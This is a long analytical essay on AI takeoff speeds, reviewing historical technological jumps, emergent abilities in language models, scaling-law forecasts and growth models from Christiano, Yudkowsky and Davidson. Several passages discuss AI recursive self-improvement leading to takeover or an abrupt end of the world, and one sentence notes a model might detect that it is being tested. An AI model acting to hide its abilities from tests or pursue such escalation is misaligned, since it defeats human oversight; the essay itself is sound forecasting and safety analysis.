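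*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is a useful check because it did not select its cases by looking for jumps. It forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available before each date. Costs tended to fall exponentially, at rates that differed between technologies. In the paper's model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and because shocks persist, longer-range forecasts are less reliable. A gradualist would expect this pattern. But a technology needs years of price data to be included in such a study, so the method is poorly suited to detecting the arrival of something with no predecessor.

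How often jumps appear depends at least as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of technology. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. It found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features, but in none of the six trends in performance. These are small samples, but AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a plausible reason for the difference: people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

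Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. They brought a leap in explosive power per kilogram, but there is no sign of a matching leap in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent explosive power, and the first nine averaged about $111,000 per ton when the cost of the whole project is included. The TNT price covers only the explosive material, so the comparison makes the bomb look relatively more expensive than it was, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak.

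The atomic bomb let one aircraft destroy a city, so a steady price per ton of explosive power would have been no reason for reassurance. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant complains that people choose the measure and the period to fit a narrative. That complaint applies to both sides of the AI debate. The total value of the work AI does will probably rise more smoothly than its score on any one test, but a dangerous ability may be a narrow one that no developer was trying to improve steadily.

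### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

Two of the survey's case studies come from AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without one. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and did much to start the deep learning boom, was not a jump of that size either, although there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

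The survey's ten-year threshold is demanding in a field that moves quickly. If chess ratings rose by 50 points a year, for example, a new program would have to be more than 500 points ahead of the trend to count. A program rated 500 points above its rival would score about 95% in games between them. An AI system could therefore surprise everybody without counting as a discontinuity in this survey.

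Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can also confuse two different jumps. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that when Yudkowsky uses the analogy, he means that a pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as more is added. The leap in the power of bombs had more to do with the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, which left no intermediate explosives for engineers to find. Spending also rose abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the project over a few years, soon after physicists came to believe that such weapons were plausible. Anyone using the bomb as a precedent for a jump in AI would need to say what in AI corresponds to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

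The best reason for leaving AI out of the reference class is that AI could help design its successor, which no bridge or explosive could do. Vinding would reply that machines have long helped build better machines, but in all these cases people still did the research. A base rate from such technologies describes AI reasonably well while people do most of the research on it, and less well once they no longer do.

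### Doublings of the world economy

Economic output is a broader measure than any of these, and Christiano's definition of slow takeoff can be used to test it for jumps. An economy passes if it completes a doubling in 4n years before it starts one that takes n years, where n can be any number. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies this test to estimates of world output from prehistory onwards.

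They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The centuries after 1300 are nearly a third exception. Output doubled in 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and part of the later growth was recovery from a decline.

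A gradualist can point out that the Industrial Revolution isn't on the list. Growth rose to unprecedented rates, but slower doublings preceded the faster ones. However, both clear exceptions fall around the spread of farming, which AI Impacts dates to about 9000 BC. If the relevant comparison is with the few times the economy moved to a much faster kind of growth, there are perhaps two cases, and one of them, the spread of farming, failed the test.

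The ancient data are weak evidence either way. The researchers took their figures from Wikipedia, which relies mostly on a dataset that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. Nobody recorded world output in 4000 BC, so the figures are reconstructions. The estimates for the earliest periods are thousands of years apart, so they wouldn't show a rapid doubling that happened between two of them. A modest error in one estimate could also create an exception or remove it.

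### Steady improvement and abrupt adoption

A technology can improve smoothly and still be adopted abruptly. Suppose a machine does the job of a worker who costs $20 an hour, and its hourly cost falls by 20% a year. No firm will use it at $24 an hour, but every firm will a year later, when it costs $19.20. Real firms have different costs, which spreads adoption out, but the more similar their costs are, the more abrupt adoption will be. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that technologies usually spread like this, with rapid gains in each place once they become worth using. He cites research on American factories.

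*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) complicates the familiar story that electricity took decades to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it. The paper examines manufacturing in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry cheap electricity far, so industries that had needed a lot of power before electrification stood to gain most only if they were near a hydroelectric plant. The researchers therefore measured the gap between power-intensive industries and others, and compared that gap in counties within 70 kilometres of a plant with the gap in counties further away. This removes any advantage that a whole industry or a whole county had for other reasons.

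Near the plants, productivity in power-intensive industries was an extra 4% ahead by 1900 and about 11% ahead by 1920, and the lead then stayed at about that level. A nationwide comparison of industries that ignored location found no benefit until 1930. Use of electric power grew much faster than productivity. The average industry went from less than 0.005 electric horsepower per worker in 1890 to about 0.5 in 1910, a hundredfold increase from a tiny base.

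Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, more than the need to reorganise. Factories that could get cheap power changed quickly, adding machinery and replacing craftsmen with less skilled production workers within about ten years. These changes built on earlier work, since a tenth of manufacturing patents already concerned electricity by 1895. The gain of 11% over two decades was also too small to count as explosive growth.

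The finding weakens one common reason for expecting a slow AI transition, that firms always need decades to adapt to a general-purpose technology. Electricity could spread only as transmission lines were built, but a company can sell access to an AI model to anyone with an internet connection. Shortages of computing power could still slow adoption, as distance from a dam once did. If they don't, the effects on workers and markets could arrive suddenly, even without a jump in any measure of AI capability.

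### Why rare jumps are weak evidence of safety

The historical record moderately supports continuity over calendar time. Most technologies improve without sudden jumps equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate, especially on the measures buyers care about, so anyone who predicts such a jump in AI needs a specific reason for it. The record supports the continuity thesis itself less directly, because a smooth trend in performance doesn't show that the systems along it differ only in degree.

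The record gives almost no support for inferring modest danger from smooth progress, because the size of a jump has little to do with how much harm a technology does. The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of its time by one measure, but its owners mostly just lost money on it. The Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris in 1918, was a jump of more than 200 years in the height a projectile could reach, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Cigarettes and coal smoke, on the other hand, have killed many millions of people without any comparable leap in technology. Chess programs went from losing to the world champion to being unbeatable by any human, and AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in that trend.

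## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Language models allow a cleaner test of continuity per unit of input than records of past technologies, which reflect simultaneous changes in materials, methods and budgets. Researchers can train a series of models by the same recipe, varying only the size, the data or the amount of computation, and see whether performance rises smoothly.

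### Smooth curves for prediction error

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. Researchers measure its error by the loss, which is −ln p averaged over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computation, as long as the other inputs weren't in short supply. For computation C, spent on a model of the best size for the budget, the law was

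L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Changing a network's proportions while keeping its size fixed made a difference of only a few percent.

Those models are tiny by current standards, and later work has revised the details. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and used about as much computation, but scored about seven points higher on a broad exam. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two teams had counted parameters differently. Researchers now usually add a constant to the law to account for the part of a text that no model could predict.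 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions give different slopes.

Chinchilla was more capable than Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same amount of computation. A scaling law describes the results of one training method, and a better method shifts the whole curve. The law doesn't limit how large that shift can be.

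### Abilities that seemed to jump

People care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add numbers or write programs, and the curves for tests of such abilities often looked quite different from the loss curves. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

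One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but the rise came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

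Such a pattern also misled experts in a second case. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested the network's design or its training objective as possible reasons. Greater scale turned out to be enough, because Google's later PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

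However, the threshold for the same task varied between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason.

### The scoring critique

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all n tokens are right, then

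accuracy ≈ pⁿ.

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false but consider close enough. For a 30-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.90 means 4% of answers are fully correct, 0.95 means 21%, and 0.99 means 74%. A steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump in the share of fully correct answers.

Two other features of the early studies exaggerated the effect. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so small models can look completely incapable when they aren't. The models were also far apart in size. GPT-3 had versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, with none in between, so even a gradual rise between them would look like a single step.

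Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with GPT-3 models. They kept the models' answers but scored each one by how many tokens would have to change to correct it. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with size. When they went back to all-or-nothing marking but used many more questions, every model scored above chance. They also examined the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match with the right answer or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. Some of LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests vanished when the score took account of the probability the model gave to the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image models, which nobody had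 thought of as having emergent abilities, by inventing a harsh enough score.

The formula only partly explains GPT-3's addition scores. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), after seeing a few examples, the largest model correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions, 80.4% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. If the three-digit score reflected a fixed accuracy per digit, that accuracy would be about 93%, and the formula would predict around 75% for four digits and 70% for five. The real scores were much lower, so each digit must have been harder to get right in long sums than in short ones.

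Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the critique. They showed that the loss on six emergent tasks was already improving while the scores were still flat, but said this doesn't explain when the scores will start to rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the critique had not fully refuted emergence. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes some evidence for their view, from work in which models stay at chance on a hard task until their overall loss falls below a certain level. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported such thresholds in 2024 and found them under continuous scores as well.

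Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that the result might put to rest the worry about models with unpredictable new capabilities. The paper makes a narrower claim, that some reported emergent abilities appear to be a mirage, and explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. The narrower claim seems right, because the critique removes most of the early evidence for sudden jumps but doesn't show that they never happen.

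### When the world also scores all or nothing

All-or-nothing marking can match what people need. A proof with one false step is invalid, and an intruder who gets past four of five locks is still outside. On such tasks, smooth progress on the individual steps produces a sudden practical ability to complete the whole task. The table applies the same formula to longer tasks, using steps instead of tokens.

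| Accuracy per step | All 30 steps right | All 300 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 21% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 74% |

Someone who tracked only the 300-step task would see no successes as per-step accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.95, and few at 0.99. One more improvement would then let the system complete the task most of the time. A system has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69 ÷ (1 − p) steps without error, where p is its per-step accuracy, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can manage.

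A gradualist can accept that useful or dangerous abilities may arrive abruptly and still hold that people could have seen them coming by measuring the individual steps. Someone who worries about abrupt change can fully accept the scoring critique, because a bank attack that needs every step to work may start succeeding abruptly even if p rises smoothly. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone will identify and measure the right steps beforehand.

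Real tasks often tolerate more errors than the formula does. A translation with one clumsy sentence is still useful, and a programmer can run the code, read the error message and try again. A system that catches half of its own mistakes effectively halves its error rate. These effects make some transitions more gradual but may make others sharper, since a model that learns to check its work would improve at many long tasks at once. Schaeffer and colleagues also report knowing of no study of whether human judgments of quality have their own thresholds.

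### Abrupt changes inside a network

Other experiments follow a single network through training and find changes that are harder to attribute to scoring. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables, such as division in clock arithmetic with 97 hours. In one run, a network with about 400,000 parameters, tiny even then, memorised the half of the table it was shown within about a thousand training steps, but took close to a million steps to get the other half right. Power and colleagues call this late switch from memorising to general understanding "grokking".

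Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain much of this by the size of the network's weights, which make up most of its parameters. A network with large weights can easily fit its training data, but it handles new data well only when the weights are in a middle range. If training starts with large weights, the network memorises first and generalises later, as its weights drift slowly towards that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on the mathematical tables, so the delay depends heavily on the set-up. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking outside neural networks, in linear regression and other simple statistical models.

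Grokking may also be less abrupt than it looks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned addition in clock arithmetic and found that the mechanism behind the general solution had been growing steadily before the test score improved. They could detect the coming change by measuring that mechanism, but they designed the measurement after working out how the finished network did the task, which nobody can do for an ability that hasn't appeared yet.

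Induction heads are an example from networks trained on ordinary text. An induction head is a component that looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, studied 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, these heads formed during a short period after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose sharply at the same time. The timing did not match any planned change in the training settings, and some of the small models showed the same shift when the researchers trained them on a different dataset.

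Smaller experiments tie the sudden improvement more closely to induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of a small transformer drops suddenly to almost nothing, and its accuracy reaches 99.99%, just as the induction heads form. Disabling the direct route from the first layer to the output after that hardly changes the accuracy, which suggests that the accuracy comes from the heads in the second layer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the timing of the change follows a rule in a simplified two-layer model. The training time before the heads form grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads at once.

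These experiments show that smooth training can produce sudden reorganisation. But they are weak evidence about the abilities that worry people, because most of the networks were very small and each learned a single skill. A large modern model trains on trillions of tokens and would pass the induction-head stage very early.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model learns a huge number of separate skills, each fairly suddenly, starting with those that reduce its loss most. The loss averages over all these skills, so it would still fall smoothly. A task that needs several skills together would become possible only once the model had learned the last of them. This remains a hypothesis, and Schaeffer and colleagues say it deserves more study.

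### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

If abilities are continuous in a useful sense, researchers should be able to predict them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. Researchers have since studied how often such predictions succeed.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing data on how a model's loss relates to its performance on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

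One problem is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If the loss on arithmetic answers fell no faster than the overall loss in Kaplan and colleagues' law, raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 would take about 10²⁰ times as much computation. Models have improved that much on many tasks with vastly less, so particular skills must follow their own curves. The choice of training text affects those curves. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models trained with the same computing budget but different mixtures of text ended up with different abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that reach the same loss on the same body of text have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks, and a lower loss sometimes goes with worse performance.

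More flexible methods do better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark scores directly from the training budget, without using the loss. It tests its law on twelve benchmarks in 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced simple formulas with a neural network trained to extend the performance records of openly available models. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. It also worked on kinds of models and tasks it had not been trained on. This is a good result, although an average error of two points could include a large miss on one important task.

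All these forecasts concern what a model learns from predicting text. Developers then train the model further, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that this further training leaves wide differences in performance between models whose initial training used similar amounts of computation.

### Abilities gained by reinforcement learning

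Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of response that earned a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to find out whether its effects are predictable. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B),

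where R is the share of attempts that succeed after computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Plotted against the logarithm of computation, it is an S, with the fastest gains in the middle.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run on mathematics problems, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours worked up to 45,000. These are extrapolations of two to three times, far less than the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI claimed for GPT-4. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the fits left out roughly the first 1,500 hours, when progress was less regular.

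The ceiling also depended on how the model was trained. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better with little compute turned out worse with a lot. A forecast of the ceiling made before such a fix would have been too low.

Predictions for other subjects are less reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also fitted scaling curves to their runs, and the quality of the forecasts varied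 with the training mixture and the kind of task.

The BoxNet result gives some support to gradualists, because the untrained model could already solve a third of the puzzles given enough tries. Sampling many attempts from a weak model can therefore reveal an ability before it becomes reliable, though it might miss some abilities. In a comparison on 240 questions, about 13% of the trained Qwen model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or just rare.

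Two other results are more encouraging for forecasters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicts its performance afterwards, and that the relation becomes more regular with more reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for agents playing two video games, over increases in computation of up to a hundredfold. Elo ratings, which compare players with one another, were much easier to predict than average game scores, so the choice of measure matters here too.

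### Which kind of continuity the experiments support

The evidence for continuity is strongest when progress is measured per unit of input, especially if the output is prediction error. It is reasonably good for scores on known tests when the training text and recipe stay fixed. It is weaker when developers change the recipe, as they constantly do, or when the ability is in a different field from the training. Forecasts also assume that a test score reflects what a model can do, which may be false if the model detects that it is being tested.

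These forecasts cover only abilities that somebody has thought to test. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which Melanie Mitchell co-wrote, points out that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps in scores and for abilities that nobody trained a model to have. The scoring critique addresses the first use. An ability of the second kind could grow smoothly and still surprise everyone, because nobody was measuring it.

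The experiments leave continuity over calendar time open, because they plot performance against computation, data or model size and not against dates.

The continuity thesis claims continuity of kind, and the experiments can be read as supporting or opposing it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Tom Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models seemed not to understand the question, middle-sized ones answered "George Washington" to both, and only the larger ones got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout. That is compatible with the largest models simply having more of what the others had, but also with only the largest models understanding the word "second". The loss curve also has no point marked "human-level", so its smoothness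 can't show how far along it human-level AI lies.

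## Growth models and how fast continuous progress can be

Scaling experiments do not show how quickly capability will rise once AI systems do part of the research. The best-known gradualist answer is Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds.

### Weaker systems first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It would be nearly as useful, so it would change the economy and the military balance nearly as much. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had already transformed.

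The argument assumes that people want to make money. If a project can raise a given sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profited by spending half as much on a system that could transform the world but not take it over. Christiano uses similar reasoning against several proposed causes of a sudden break. He argues that if general reasoning is very useful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, while those systems are still weak in other ways. He also argues that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, and that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be contributing so little that their leaving will hardly affect it.

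On this view, a slow takeoff brings large changes sooner. Weak systems that speed up research bring forward the arrival of strong ones, so a slow takeoff doesn't mean the same wait for human-level AI followed by extra years. Christiano thought policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond to it, but only a few years, in a very rapidly changing world. He was not certain they would get those years, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate.

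### Yudkowsky's objections

In the 2021 discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have a precursor, but denies that the precursor must have a proportionate effect. A system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas behind its successor and be of little use. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so. He also doubts that there is a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

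His AI example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he says added few new ideas to earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano expected the trend to look smooth after allowing for the rise in spending when a large team took over from individual programmers, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail. He added that progress surges most easily where people have spent little, and that human-level AI will come from an industry that has already invested enormous sums. This answer is reasonable, but it makes smooth progress depend on the state of the industry, which the continuity thesis doesn't cover.

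Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker systems would have time to transform the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if testing and approval take months, and a machine that builds houses is subject to the same planning laws as a human builder. He therefore expects economic growth to stay close to its usual rate until a system appears that can get around such obstacles, and he expects the world to end abruptly at that point.

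Yudkowsky's objection about feedback is the most important for line 2. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. He points out that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different results. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would shrink to about 45 with a factor of 0.999 and grow to about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. A small, smooth change in AI's ability to improve itself could likewise determine whether self-improvement dies out or grows explosively.

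The analogy is less helpful about speed. After 100 generations, the second population would be only about 22% larger than the first. A reactor goes through thousands of generations quickly because each lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a new generation of AI systems takes months to develop and train. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement could be a month or even an hour. That would require AI generations to become much shorter, and his reactor example gives no reason to expect this.

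Christiano's estimate starts from the point where AI contributes about as much to progress as people do. He asks why, if AI could overtake people when doubling its ability takes a year, it would do so only when doubling takes ten seconds. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, they also discussed a system that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, and Christiano said that another doubling might follow in six months and the next in three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year, so even Christiano's gradualist view allows research to speed up enormously within a year of its first doubling.

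Christiano also described how caution could produce a sudden takeoff. If people refuse to use AI in AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and later start using it, gains that would have come over years could arrive together.

### Three continuous curves

A simple growth model shows how much can vary while progress stays continuous:

dA/dt = gA^(1+e).

Here A is capability, g is the initial rate of growth, and e says whether progress makes further progress easier. If e is zero, capability grows by a constant percentage. If e is negative, each proportional gain is harder than the last, and if it is positive, each is easier. When e isn't zero, the time needed to reach capability A from a starting value of 1 is

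t = (1 − A^(−e)) ÷ (eg).

Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for a starting rate of 0.5 a year.

| e | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.66 years | 2.34 years | 3.31 years | 122 years |
| 0 | 1.39 years | 1.39 years | 1.39 years | 13.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.17 years | 0.83 years | 0.59 years | 3.9 years |

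In the last case, A grows without bound as year 4 approaches. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow growth before then. Still, all three curves are continuous up to that point, and they are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, A is 1.56 in the slowest case, 1.65 in the middle one and 1.78 in the fastest. A small error in measuring the first year could make it impossible to tell whether a thousandfold gain would take four years or more than a century.

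Continuous progress is therefore not necessarily slow. A gradualist has to argue that e is low or that a limit takes effect early. In Christiano's example of halving intervals, e is 1.

Matthew Barnett made the same point without equations in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). In 2014, image generators called generative adversarial networks could produce crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018, they could produce nearly photorealistic ones. Researchers got there through many small improvements and more computation, and no single project leapt ahead. Barnett also notes that power can be very unequal even when progress is continuous. Rifles improved gradually, but countries that could manufacture them had a large advantage over those that couldn't.

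Barnett still finds some reassurance in continuity. If each system is only slightly better than the last, people can use existing systems to monitor new ones and deal with faults as they appear. He compares the likely failures to a bad product launch, like Windows Vista's. His argument would be stronger if he specified how much time people have between versions. In the fastest case in the table, the tenth doubling takes 19 days. Automated monitoring might keep up with that, but a legislature or a safety team that needs months to investigate a fault would not.

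Two opposing effects determine e. Once AI does the research, better AI supplies more research labour, but easy discoveries also run out. Suppose the useful research done in a year is proportional to A^a, and the research needed for each further percentage gain is proportional to A^b. Then e = a − b. While people do all the research, a is zero, so any increase in difficulty makes e negative, and steady growth requires ever more researchers. Automation raises a, so it can make e positive even if b stays the same.

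### Davidson's compute-centred model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much fuller model in 2023. His *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counts AI as able to automate a task if organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year and enough computing power exists to replace everyone who does it.

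The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can automate more tasks. This automation attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute further. The length of the takeoff depends on how much effective compute must grow to get from 20% to full automation, and on how fast it grows in between.

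The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* reduce this to a short calculation:

1. Over the previous decade, effective compute in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 of that, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computation 0.1.
2. During takeoff, spending might contribute only 0.3, because budgets and chip supplies are limited. With AI helping the research, algorithms might contribute 0.8 and cheaper computation 0.2. The total is 1.3 orders of magnitude a year.
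3. The gap between 20% and full automation is about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Dividing 3.5 by 1.3 gives roughly three years.

The gap is the hardest number to estimate. Intelligence appears to rise steeply with brain size, and automating just a fifth of a job is awkward in practice. Both points suggest a small gap. But the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI suits some far better than others, which suggests a large one. If the gap is one order of magnitude and growth is two orders of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts about six months. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude and growth is half an order of magnitude a year, it lasts 16 years.

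In the median result, world output doubles about every 21 years when full automation is a decade away. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years at two years away, and 0.7 years at one year away. Davidson thinks superintelligence would more likely than not follow within twelve months of full automation.

The exact figure of three years deserves little weight. Davidson's personal probabilities, which he said were not robust, were about 25% for a takeoff shorter than a year and 80% for one shorter than ten. The model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use, both of which could slow takeoff. It also assumes that capability depends only on computation and algorithms and rises continuously, which excludes the sudden breaks that Yudkowsky worries about. The model is useful for testing line 2 because it assumes the kind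 of continuity gradualists believe in, yet its median takeoff is still shorter than the term of most governments.

### Feedback through software alone

Software may be the fastest part of the process, since a company can copy and install a better algorithm without building a factory. Davidson illustrates how much automation could matter here with an example in which 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Because ideas get harder to find, he assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work when human-level AI arrives, or 4 million researcher-years.

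Suppose a company trains a human-level system using 10³² operations over four months. If it then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run copies that each need 10¹⁶ operations a second, it can run about 100 million of them. Simple division gives a doubling time of about two weeks, and Davidson puts it at about a month. The estimated doubling time is short because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.

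But these copies would have to share computers. AI researchers need to train models to test their ideas, as well as think and code. A hundred million copies with the computing budget of a few thousand researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results, so they would probably get much less done than one would expect from so many researchers.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether such limits would stop the feedback. Using evidence on past returns to research, they argue that AI could improve software fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They think researchers might also find ways around two other bottlenecks, the months needed to train a system from scratch and the computation needed for experiments. Better algorithms have reduced the computation that training runs and experiments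 require, so the same computers could run more of them as software improved.

That workaround depends on results from experiments on small models also holding for large ones, and attempts to predict the abilities of larger models have a mixed record. More small experiments would still be useful, but a company might have to wait for a full-scale run to find out whether an improvement was real.

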